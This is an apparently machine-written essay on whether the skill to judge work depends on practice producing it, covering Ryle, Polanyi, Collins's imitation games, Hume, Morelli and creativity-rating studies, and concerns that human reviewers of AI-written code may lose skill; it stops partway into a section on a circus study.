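# Whether the skill to judge work depends on practice at producing it

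## What it means to judge work and to produce it, and how the skill to judge is measured

Editors judge novels, auditors judge accounts, and gymnastics judges score vaults they may never have performed. Many people who check work for a living first learned to do that work themselves, and people often assume that this is how they learned to judge it. The assumption raises three questions: whether a person can learn to judge work without producing any, whether producing it teaches something that practice at judging does not, and whether people who stop producing it still notice subtle errors. Philosophers have argued over these questions, and psychologists have tested parts of them on chess players, athletes, radiologists and programmers.

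Software engineering has made these questions pressing. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, according to the same prospectus. At OpenAI, a team working on the principle "Humans steer. Agents execute" spent five months building a software product in which nobody typed a line of code by hand (Lopopolo, *Harness engineering*, 2026).

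In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that people would stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code matched theirs in quality, and it judged the two to be roughly level already. One employee quoted there had written no code for about five months. Yet Anthropic does not expect that it could safely let Claude build its own successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Its plans therefore depend on people who can judge code they did not write, even though they may soon have written very little code themselves.

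### Where producing ends and judging begins

Producing work here means making a first version of it oneself, such as by writing code, performing a leap, preparing accounts, or flying an aircraft by hand. Judging means deciding whether existing work is correct or good, which includes finding its errors. A reviewer is anyone who judges work made by another person or a machine. A review-only judge is a reviewer who has never produced the kind of work they judge, or no longer does.

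In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Gan (2026) makes nearly the same distinction and tries to measure it. Execution is producing a first-pass output, and evaluation is judging whether that output is correct and fit for use. Gan scored all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, a database of American occupations, by how far each consists of execution. Four people who could not see the scores then rated a random sample of 200 tasks. Their average rating correlated at 0.81 with Gan's score, which is high, but the four disagreed so much that Gan concludes no single correct value exists for an individual task. The distinction seems good enough for comparing kinds of work but unreliable for classifying individual tasks.

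Producing work involves judging it, which is one reason the two skills are hard to separate. A programmer writes a function, runs it, sees it fail, reads it again and finds the mistake. A year of producing is therefore also a year of judging one's own work, usually with quick feedback on whether the judgement was right. If producers turn out to be good judges, the checking they did along the way may be the reason. Judging can also involve producing, as when an auditor recalculates a total or a code reviewer writes a small test to check a suspicion.

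Radiology is awkward to classify because a radiologist who reads a scan writes the first version of a report, which looks like producing, but the content of the report is a judgement about what the scan shows. Gan counts diagnosis as evaluation for this reason, and counts surgery as execution. A radiologist who starts working with AI therefore moves from reading scans unaided to checking readings that the AI proposes, not from producing to judging. If radiologists who work with AI became worse at reading alone, that would show that unaided judging needs practice at unaided judging, but not that judging scans needs practice at anything else.

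### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"You have to do it to judge it" can mean at least four things.

The claim that skill at judging work depends on practice at producing it can mean that people must produce work to learn to judge it. This is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute, since one good judge who has never produced such work would disprove it.

The claim that judging depends on producing can mean merely that producing helps. On this reading, an hour of producing improves a person's judging more than an hour of studying examples or reviewing, or improves a part of it that studying or reviewing doesn't. Excellent critics who never wrote a novel don't count against this claim, because they might have been even better if they had tried.

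Dependence on practice can mean that people who already have the skill to judge work must keep producing it to retain that skill. Learning a skill may require something that keeping it does not. A child may need a teacher to learn to read, then go on reading for sixty years without one. So even conclusive proof that every good code reviewer learned by writing code would not show whether reviewers lose the skill when they stop writing it.

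The last claim, by contrast, is that reviewing work can replace producing it, either for newcomers acquiring the skill to judge or for veterans maintaining it. If so, production may be unnecessary for good judgement, even if it has been the usual way to acquire it. The claim could be true of veterans but not of newcomers.

Evidence that experience helps people judge work is often taken as evidence that they need practice at producing it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said that only people with experience and judgement could have recognised the flaw. This supports the view that experience helps, but it doesn't show whether the experience had to come from writing code, or whether reading a lot of code or watching systems fail would have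 been enough. It also doesn't show whether the same engineer would still see the danger after five years of only reviewing code.

### The worry as an argument

Some of the staff in that survey feared that the deeper skills they need "for both writing and critiquing code" would waste away. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put this fear bluntly: "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities needed to supervise them, and that supervisors will be least ready in the rare cases where they are needed most. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a similar warning and lists reduced practice and missing feedback among the causes.

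The part of the worry that concerns skill can be laid out as an argument:

1. Producing work built the reviewers' ability to spot subtle errors in it.
2. Skills that people do not practise decay.
3. Judging draws on the skills that decay when production stops.
4. Reviewing does not exercise those skills enough to keep them up.

If all four premises hold, people who move from producing to reviewing will gradually lose their ability to spot subtle errors. If any premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows, though it might still be true for another reason.

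People usually defend the first two premises, which are probably the least contentious. Most current reviewers of code learned by writing it, and nobody disputes that many skills fade with disuse, although how fast depends on the skill. The third premise deserves more attention than it gets, because the skills that fade may not be the ones that judging uses. A programmer who stops writing code may forget the exact names of library functions and type loops more slowly, but still see at once that two processes will overwrite each other's data. The fourth premise is open to doubt because reviewing is itself practice. Whether that practice maintains the right abilities depends on how the person reviews and whether they ever find out what they missed.

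It is possible to build the fourth premise into a theory without noticing. Gan models the growth of a worker's judging skill, $s$, roughly like this:

$$s_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,s_t + \Phi(\text{production done in period } t)$$

Each period the worker loses a fraction $\delta$ of the skill and gains an amount $\Phi$ that depends on how much work they produced. The formula has no term for reviewing, so by assumption someone who reviews all day and produces nothing loses the fraction $\delta$ every period. Gan introduces the link from production to judgement with an "if". If the link holds, Gan predicts a shortage of qualified evaluators once today's juniors should have become seniors, but describes this prediction as untested. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) makes a more permissive assumption in a related model, where simulations or independent diagnosis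 may replace routine production.

Mitchell and colleagues group together several different problems, and the argument above concerns only one of them, the loss of skill. Much of the research they review is about tiredness from approving many requests, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests, and losing track of what an agent is doing. These are serious problems for oversight, but a reviewer can have all of them on the first day of the job without having lost any skill. Gan and Gan distinguish between a reviewer who has lost track of what is going on, one who trusts the machine too readily, and one who has become less skilled. These problems also need different remedies. More practice at writing code would do little for an engineer who approves changes unread because forty more are waiting.

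Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working. They add that users increasingly report trouble concentrating, and that brain recordings of people who wrote essays with AI showed reduced connectivity. The tools do differ in this way, but the argument is about how many errors a reviewer finds, and neither self-reports nor brain recordings measure that.

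### Counting catches and false alarms

Measuring the skill to judge work requires both the catch rate, which is the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. The catch rate is nearly useless on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

Two numbers are awkward to compare, however, since a stricter reviewer will have more of both. Psychologists handle this with a measure of sensitivity called d' ("d-prime"). The idea behind it is that each item gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Flawed items give a stronger impression on average than sound ones, but both kinds vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer flags everything above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more errors and also raises more false alarms, while the distance between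 the curves stays where it was. That distance, in standard deviations, is d':

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who flags sound and flawed items at the same rate has a d' of zero, however many errors they catch.

A study from July 2026 supplies real numbers. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve videos unaided. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and marked how far they agreed with each. The researchers had secretly changed some of the scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable seeded errors: known errors that an experimenter plants in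 otherwise checked material. The raters knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. They caught 44% of the seeded errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. Hence

$$d' = z(0.44) - z(0.10) = -0.15 - (-1.28) \approx 1.13$$

A hypothetical reviewer who catches 60% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 30% would have a d' of about 0.78, since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.30) is −0.52. This reviewer catches more errors than the raters in the study but is worse at telling flawed work from sound work. In a batch of 100 items of which 10 are flawed, the reviewer would find 6 of the errors and wrongly flag 27 sound items, while the raters would on average find between 4 and 5 and wrongly flag 9. If the raters relaxed their standard until they also wrongly flagged 30% of sound items, the model predicts that they would catch about 73% of the errors.

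An organisation might prefer the invented reviewer to raters who keep their stricter cutoff if a missed error does far more harm than a wasted hour. That choice is about where to set the cutoff, which an instruction can change quickly, whereas sensitivity has to be learned and might decay.

In the EduPanel study, the errors were in the AI's scores and not in the videos, so the raters were checking a proposed judgement, much as a radiologist checks a machine's reading. All twelve raters had taught, so the study doesn't compare producers with non-producers. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. With the same 10% false-alarm rate, those figures correspond to a d' of about 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41. A reviewer's sensitivity therefore varies with the size of the error, and an average could easily conceal a loss confined to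 subtle errors.

Tests with seeded errors also measure only how well raters catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Dong and colleagues removed any that raters would need knowledge from outside the video to detect, but one video already contained such an error. Its narrator said that DNA is copied in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, but it is copied before division begins. Despite their teaching experience, all twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video unaided, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake.

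Small tests also give imprecise estimates of d'. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half the flawed cases and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. In a test of that size, the difference of 0.35 between the EduPanel raters and the invented reviewer could easily be chance.

### Why comparing producers with non-producers misleads

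Once there is a good measure, the natural study is to give work with the same seeded errors to people who produce that kind of work and people who don't, and compare their d'. Such studies are cheap to run, but their results are hard to interpret.

People are not assigned to production at random. Those who take up programming or gymnastics, and especially those who stay, tend to have had an aptitude for it from the start, and the same aptitude may make them good judges. Producers also know more about the subject in general. A working programmer has read documentation, learned about past failures and talked to colleagues about which shortcuts cause problems, and could in principle have done all of that without writing any code. Someone who has produced for fifteen years has usually judged for fifteen years as well, so comparing them with a newcomer who has done neither cannot separate the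 effects of producing from those of judging. For retention, the bias can run in either direction, since people who stop producing are often older and have often stopped because they were promoted for good judgement.

Matching the groups on age, training and years in the field removes some of this, but only the differences the researcher thought to record. Random assignment deals with the rest. To study how people acquire the skill, a researcher could randomly assign half of a group of beginners to produce work and half to review it, with the same hours and material and equally good feedback, and then test everyone on new cases, some sound and some flawed. Participants have to take the test without an automated checker, or their scores will partly reflect the checker's performance.

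A test of retention needs people who are already skilled. Some would go on producing work, some would only review it and some would do neither, and the study would measure everyone's d' before the split and at intervals afterwards. The group that does neither is easy to leave out, but the fourth premise can't be tested without it. Reviewing preserves little of the skill if the review-only group declines as fast as that group, and is enough to maintain it if they decline no faster than the producers.

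Long experiments are hard to run because few employers would let a researcher choose at random which of their engineers may write code for the next three years. Short experiments on learning are more practical. In one, Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but had never used a Python library called Trio. They built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. An experiment like this can show what engineers learn from an hour or two of work, but not how much skill they lose over several years without writing code.

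## Tacit knowledge and the claim that only those who can do can judge

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic argument that a judge must be able to do the thing judged. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the second chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that to understand a skilled performance, a spectator needs "some degree of competence in performances of that kind." In his view, a critic of prose, experiments or embroidery must at least know how to write, experiment or sew.

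Ryle was attacking the idea that people understand each other by guessing at hidden mental events behind what they see and hear. He put skill in the place of guesswork, roughly like this:

1. Following a performance intelligently is itself an exercise of skill.
2. The spectator applies the same rules and criteria as the performer, and both are on the alert for the same mistakes.
3. Performing and judging are therefore two uses of one body of know-how.
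4. So a person without the know-how to perform cannot judge.

His example is the clove hitch. Someone who knows how to tie this knot uses that knowledge when tying it, and also when teaching it, criticising a clumsy attempt, or working out which mistake caused a bad knot.

The first two steps are plausible. The fourth doesn't follow from the third, because a body of know-how with many uses can be learned in part. A person might learn to spot a badly tied hitch, and even to say where it went wrong, without being able to tie one well. To rule this out, Ryle needs the extra premise that people never learn the part used in judging without also learning the part used in performing, and he gives no argument for it.

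Ryle softened the conclusion. He wrote that a good drama critic may be an indifferent actor or playwright, and that there could be no pupils if understanding a skill required complete mastery of it. An ordinary chess player can partly follow a champion's play, though never as quickly or surely as the champion. A judge also does not need to be able to explain the verdict. For example, a well-trained sailor boy can see that a knot is wrong without being able to describe the right one. Ryle never said how much competence is enough. He also wrote about what critics know how to do, rather than what they still do. A novelist who gave up writing ten years ago presumably still knows how to write, so Ryle's argument gives no direct support to the claim that reviewers must keep producing.

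### What passes from master to apprentice

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave reasons to doubt that a critic could learn to judge from a manual of stated criteria, without practice. He began by observing that skilled people follow rules that they do not know as such (quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to say how. Polanyi thought stated rules were useful only to people who could fit them into practical knowledge they already had.

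Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can show but not fully put into words, so learners have to pick it up by example from someone who has it. Polanyi held that this is true of both manual skill and connoisseurship, the trained ability to tell good from bad or one kind from another. He discussed both in the same chapter.

Polanyi's account supports the view that people learn to judge through long practice beside someone who judges well, but it doesn't show that they have to practise producing. Trying the work is only one part of an apprenticeship. The apprentice also watches the master, hears what was wrong with the work and sees what the master accepts and rejects. Polanyi's connoisseurs include doctors, who practise diagnosing disease, and wine tasters, who practise tasting and need never have made wine.

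On a stronger reading, all knowing involves skilful action. The handbook chapter *Personal Knowing, Tacit Knowledge, and Skillful Performance* says that Polanyi insisted on this. But if reading a map counts as skilful action, so does reading a scan or someone else's code, and the principle no longer gives a reason to favour producers over reviewers.

### Fluency without the ability to do the work

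The sociologist Harry Collins spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he came to argue with them about technical matters. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. The ability to do the work is contributory expertise.

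Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, base the idea on a difference between groups and individuals. Tennis talk would not exist if nobody played tennis, but one person can learn the talk from players, and with it what playing involves. Similarly, a person who cannot sit can still recognise a chair after growing up among people who sit. Collins and Evans conjecture that talk alone can in principle make an outsider so fluent that no purely verbal test could distinguish them from a practitioner. They also hold that an outsider's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. Only this last claim contradicts Ryle, and fluency alone is not enough to support it.

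Collins and his colleagues' main test is the imitation game. A judge puts written questions to two hidden people, one from the judge's own group and one outsider pretending to belong to it, and tries to pick out the pretender. The researchers expected pretenders who had spent their lives among the group to pass. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour every day, whereas people with normal colour vision rarely hear much about being colour-blind. People with perfect pitch, who can name a note on hearing it, likewise live among people who can't.

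In lecture slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, Collins scored each set of games by the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, so 0 means the judges did no better than chance and 1 means they were always right. Judges with normal colour vision scored 0.05 when colour-blind people pretended to have normal vision, and colour-blind judges scored 0.33 when people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind. Judges scored 0.00 when people with perfect pitch pretended to lack it, and 0.73 when people without it pretended to have it. In a later set of games, judges scored 0.13 when blind people pretended to see and 0.86 when sighted people pretended to be blind.

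*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) sets out and answers the case of two critics, Ribeiro and Lima, who object that such results partly measure the judges. Colour-blind people know what others wrongly believe about them, for instance that they read traffic lights by position, so they can ask questions that expose a pretender. People with normal vision have no such questions to ask. Collins and Evans reply that a pretender must still give plausible answers. That is true, but it doesn't rule out that a score near zero could also come from easy questions. Ribeiro and Lima also argue that deep understanding needs practice, and they distinguish between learning through talk alone, by being present where the work happens, and by doing it. Collins had plenty of the second kind, so his own case can't show that talk is enough. This hardly matters for the dispute with Ryle,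 since someone who watches the work in a laboratory isn't producing it either.

### Talking like an expert and finding errors like one

A more serious objection is that passing as an expert in conversation is different from finding errors in work. A colour-blind electrician may talk about red and green as convincingly as anyone and still miss that the red and green wires are swapped. Collins and Evans themselves define the understanding they mean as the kind that shows in conversation.

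*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) used a test closer to judging. Eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Everyone answered the same question, so its difficulty did not vary. Other people then classified the transcripts one at a time as genuine or faked, and the researchers analysed how well they could tell the two apart (their sensitivity, d'). Some of these judges were sighted specialists who teach blind people to get about, and so had seen a great deal of this skill without being blind. Arsal and colleagues concluded that immersion in a group can pass on its tacit knowledge. However, the judges were deciding whether a description was genuine, not whether it described a safe way to cross.

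Collins came closest to a test of judging in his own field. In his first game, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered. Of nine physicists who read the answers, seven could not tell who was who and two took Collins for the physicist. It helped him that the rules excluded mathematics and that the organisers edited out giveaways of style. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a second game, held in 2015 with eight new questions. This time Collins also marked everybody's answers, including his own, four months after writing them. The markers did not know who had written which answer, and the highest possible mark was 32.

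| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Other physicists' answers | Social scientists' answers | Collins's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| Two physicists from other specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

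Collins's marks separated the specialists from the other physicists by ten points, and the specialists' own marks separated the two groups by eight. The two physicists from other specialties, who produce physics for a living, separated them by only four, and one of the two marked almost at random. In this small test, years of contact with the specialists' field did more for judgement than years of producing work in a neighbouring one.

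The numbers are tiny, and separating good answers from weak ones on average is easier than catching one subtle error. Collins also made mistakes. He marked down the physicists' explanation of why a future detector should go underground, convinced that it was wrong. His own explanation, that wind changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors, had been the accepted one about ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the real problem. His out-of-date knowledge produced a false alarm. He had never produced any gravitational-wave physics, so giving up production can't explain why his knowledge was out of date, but he had given up regular contact with the people who did produce it.

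Collins felt more keenly the loss of his sense of how far to trust the person making a scientific claim. That sense is part of judging the claim, and it takes years among the people concerned to develop. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field whose earlier claims had lost credibility, published a respectable-looking paper that outsiders could have taken for a report of a major discovery. Collins asked around and found that he was the only one who had read it. The physicists knew whom to ignore because they belonged to the field, and it is hard to see how building a detector alone would have taught them that.

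An argument from 2000 shows more directly what a non-producer can find. Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, a pair of detectors with arms four kilometres long, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already shown sufficiently low noise and that the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of reusing laser light that the big detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could introduce noise that hadn't appeared in the prototype, though he called such noise "technical" and thought it no threat to the design. Collins had based his case on the arguments of a dissenting LIGO scientist, so he did not find the gap unaided, but he understood the work well enough to question Barish about a real weakness in his reasoning.

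### Whether everyone who can produce can judge

Ryle's argument can also support the reverse claim, that anyone who can produce good work should be able to recognise it. This follows if performing and judging use the same know-how and a skilled performer works critically. Some AI systems are hard to reconcile with this claim, because they do demanding technical work but judge research proposals badly.

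Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at long tasks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

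Leniency can't explain these scores, because a judge choosing between two proposals doesn't need to decide how good a proposal must be to pass. TASTE differs in this respect from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to assess the methods of 1,099 machine-learning proposals and found a persistent optimism bias. Models did poorly on TASTE partly because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which means it got only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt right. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Low scores on TASTE may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the task as well as poor judgement.

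It is also unclear whether these models are good at producing what they judged. Writing code and running experiments is a different skill from thinking of a promising experiment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities and found that the proposals fell well short, especially in turning a direction into a concrete approach. Experts who did not know the source of each proposal rated the AI ones furthest behind on expected success. Ryle would have expected a model that is mediocre at devising proposals to be mediocre at choosing between them too. An older result counts against him more clearly. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* reports Si, Yang and Hashimoto's finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote proposals that could compete with human experts' but evaluated proposals less well.

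The human results in *TASTE* are at least as hard to reconcile with the reverse claim, that those who can do can judge. All ten raters did safety research themselves, yet before discussion their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They disagreed in part because one of them had misread the proposal (17% of cases) or did not know about relevant earlier work (9%). More often they had different expectations about how well a technique would work, or weighed importance against feasibility differently. A commenter on LessWrong put the time spent at about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion so quickly. The researchers might agree more after a day's thought, but being able to do research did not make them reliable judges of proposals at the speed at which much reviewing happens.

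### The version of Ryle's claim that survives

Ryle's view is hard to reconcile with Collins's marking if it means that a judge must be able to carry out the work. If it means only that a judge needs some relevant know-how, it is nearly trivial, since skill at judging is itself know-how. A version in between is still worth holding, in which the judge must share the standards of the practice and know the options open to the person doing the work, well enough to see what they were attempting and where it could have gone wrong. Ryle's example of a commentator on Plato fits this version, since he needs little philosophical originality, but his comments are worthless if he can't appreciate the force of an argument. The marks of the two unacquainted social scientists suggest that this competence is hard to acquire. Producing work may be the fastest or surest way to acquire it, but Ryle's argument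 doesn't show that it is the only way.

Collins and Evans suspect that an outsider's grasp of a practice fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who still do the work, though they say the idea needs testing. If they are right, one reviewer can manage without producing work as long as colleagues nearby still produce it, but if everyone in a profession only reviewed, they would have nobody to learn from.

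## Critics, editors and connoisseurs who do not produce

People who doubt that judging work requires practice at producing it usually point to critics and editors. A film critic may never have directed a film, and an editor of novels may never have written one. Such people are counterexamples only if they are good judges. This is hard to check because a critic's reputation rests largely on other people's opinions, and a critic who disagrees with those people may be a bad judge or an unusually good one.

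### Hume's critic and the key in the barrel

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), required five things of a good critic: good sense, delicate taste, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He did not list skill at making the work. Good sense lets the critic see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. Delicacy is the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture, as a good palate does.

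Hume recommends "practice in a particular art", but the practice he describes is looking at works, not making them. He says that someone new to a kind of work gets a confused impression and can say at most that the whole is good or bad. With experience, the same person can pick out the merits and faults of each part and say how much each one matters. Hume thinks even a practised critic should go over an important work more than once. He adds that people acquire dexterity in judging "by the same means" as dexterity in execution, which probably means that each skill grows with its own practice. It could also mean that practice at execution trains both, but that reading fits badly in a paragraph about surveying finished works. Ryle also thought of judging as a skill, but he held that critics must know how to do the work.

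Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume points out that the two men would have been equally good tasters if nobody had emptied the barrel, but their skill would have been harder to prove. Agreement would have been a poor guide to who was right, because the tasters named different faults, both of them real, while the people laughing at them agreed with each other.

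A poem offers no physical proof that a critic is right, so Hume relied on general rules, drawn from works that have pleased people in many countries and ages, and on the joint verdict of good critics. He recognized that people would first have to identify the good critics, but he thought that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. That works fairly well for practice and comparison, since anyone can ask how many paintings a critic has studied. It works less well for delicacy, because if a critic reports a fault that nobody else can see, others need a separate way to find the fault before they can tell whether the critic noticed it or imagined it. Hume also allowed that good critics may differ without either being at fault, as when a reader of twenty prefers Ovid and a reader of fifty prefers Tacitus.

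### Morelli's ears and fingernails

A connoisseur's judgment about who painted a picture is easier to check than a critic's praise of it, because who painted it is a matter of fact. Giovanni Morelli (1816–1891), the most famous of these connoisseurs, studied medicine but never practised it, and learned about connoisseurship from an art dealer, according to the Dictionary of Art Historians' *Morelli, Giovanni*. Its account of his life includes no work as a painter.

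Morelli advised studying minor details of a picture, such as earlobes and fingernails, rather than its general impression. Sigmund Freud, who admired the method, explained that copyists neglect these details but every artist paints them in a characteristic way (quoted in *The Method of Morelli and Its Relation to Freudian Psychoanalysis*). A connoisseur using the method starts with pictures securely attributed to one painter, learns how that painter usually shapes an ear or a hand, and looks for the same shapes in a disputed picture. Morelli reattributed hundreds of works, 46 of them in a single Dresden gallery, according to History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli*. His method turns Hume's practice and comparison into a procedure that someone who has never painted can carry out in full.

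Morelli's method needs plenty of secure examples, as Salt points out in *Snow White meets Giovanni Morelli*. Morelli listed only three undoubted works by Giorgione, a Venetian who died young in 1510. *The "New" Giorgione* (Uglow, 2011) shows that Morelli took the painter's characteristic details from two panels in Florence that he also believed to be Giorgione's, rather than from those three. He wrote that a boy's head in another picture was so typical of Giorgione that he had "no need of further proof". Morelli seems to have relied partly on his trained eye for judgments that were credited to his method.

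Art historians can test an attribution against old documents, the picture's ownership history and technical examination. They were using X-rays by 1930, and in 1932 Johannes Wilde published X-ray studies of a Giorgione and a Titian, according to the National Gallery of Art (2006). X-rays can reveal changes that a painter made under the visible surface, which a copyist working from the finished picture would have had no reason to make.

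Such checks only partly confirm Morelli's best-known attribution. The Dresden gallery had attributed a painting of a sleeping Venus to Sassoferrato, a much later artist, and Morelli reattributed it to Giorgione. He supported this with a sixteenth-century note by Marcantonio Michiel, who had seen a naked Venus asleep in a landscape in a Venetian collection. According to DailyArt's *Sleeping Venus*, a document from 1525 reports that Giorgione began the picture and Titian completed it, but the painting's condition no longer allows anyone to say reliably who painted which parts. Morelli was therefore probably right to reject Sassoferrato. He also attributed a *Nymph and Satyr* to Giorgione, but scholars now accept it as an early work by Dosso Dossi, as Uglow notes.

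Other art historians accepted most of Morelli's reattributions, according to the Dictionary of Art Historians. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a document identifying the painter, because several leading connoisseurs of the next generation used his technique and could have shared its mistakes. A better test would count how often he was right about pictures whose painter later became certain. Even without that test, his career makes it hard to believe that only painters can learn to recognise a painter's hand.

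### Panels of raters

Psychologists who study creativity run into Hume's problem whenever they score a story or a design. They usually use the consensual assessment technique, whose rules the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Experts in the field independently rate a set of products, comparing them with each other instead of with an outside standard. If the experts agree well enough, the researchers use their ratings as the measure of creativity, which is close to a numerical version of Hume's joint verdict.

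Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, used the technique to find out how much expertise a rater needs. Ten published writers and 106 students with no special background had already rated 205 short stories by college students for creativity, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each story was titled either "Execution" or "2305". The researchers added 41 "quasi-experts", who had more experience than novices but were not recognized experts: nine working English teachers, ten trainee English teachers, ten trainee primary school teachers and twelve students doing research on creativity.

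The quasi-experts' ratings correlated at 0.89 with the writers' ratings, and the 106 novices' at 0.72. Random panels of ten novices averaged 0.56. Some of the teachers may have written fiction in their spare time, but the researchers chose them for their links to teaching, which involves a lot of reading and marking. In earlier studies that Kaufman and colleagues review, ratings by different kinds of expert, such as writers and teachers, usually correlated above 0.40 and often above 0.70. In Hickey's study of children's musical compositions, the three composers on the panel disagreed so much that she could not use their ratings, whereas music theorists and teachers agreed. Three composers are too few to generalize from, but the result does not suggest that producers are the most consistent judges.

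Agreement within a panel can mislead, partly because it depends on the panel's size. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which for $k$ raters whose ratings correlate with each other at $\bar{r}$ on average is roughly

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

The ten writers had an alpha of 0.93, which implies that any two of them correlated at about 0.57. Panels of ten novices had an average alpha of 0.53, which implies a correlation of only about 0.10 between any two. By the same formula, a panel of 106 such novices would have an alpha of 0.92, nearly the same as the writers'. Averaging many people's judgments cancels their individual quirks but keeps what they have in common, including shared mistakes.

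In an earlier study of poetry, which Kaufman and colleagues also describe, the full group of novices had an alpha of 0.94 and the experts 0.83, but the two groups' ratings correlated at only 0.22. Each group was internally consistent, but their ratings can't both have been good measures of the same thing. The ratings alone give no reason to side with the experts. Kaufman and colleagues conclude only that the novices were not judging creativity in poetry "as understood by experts in the field". Likewise, a high correlation between English teachers' ratings and those of professional writers shows that the teachers share the writers' standards, but not that those standards are right.

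In Kaufman and colleagues' second study, 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated pictures of five mousetraps rather than stories. On overall creativity, the engineering students' ratings correlated at 0.52 with the engineers' and at 0.96 with the psychology students'. The researchers infer that quasi-experts are poor substitutes for experts in a technical field. That may be true, but first-year students have had little time to learn engineering, whether by practising it or otherwise. With only five mousetraps, a correlation also has to reach about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

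On one of the mousetrap scales, participants rated how well each trap would do its job. The three groups agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.79. Nobody tested the traps to check these ratings, though it was possible to do so, and the groups may have agreed on ratings that were wrong.

### Creators and managers at the circus

In a 2016 study in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Justin Berg of Stanford's business school examined whether circus creators or managers could better predict how an audience would receive a new act. Creators invent the acts, and managers decide which ones go into shows.

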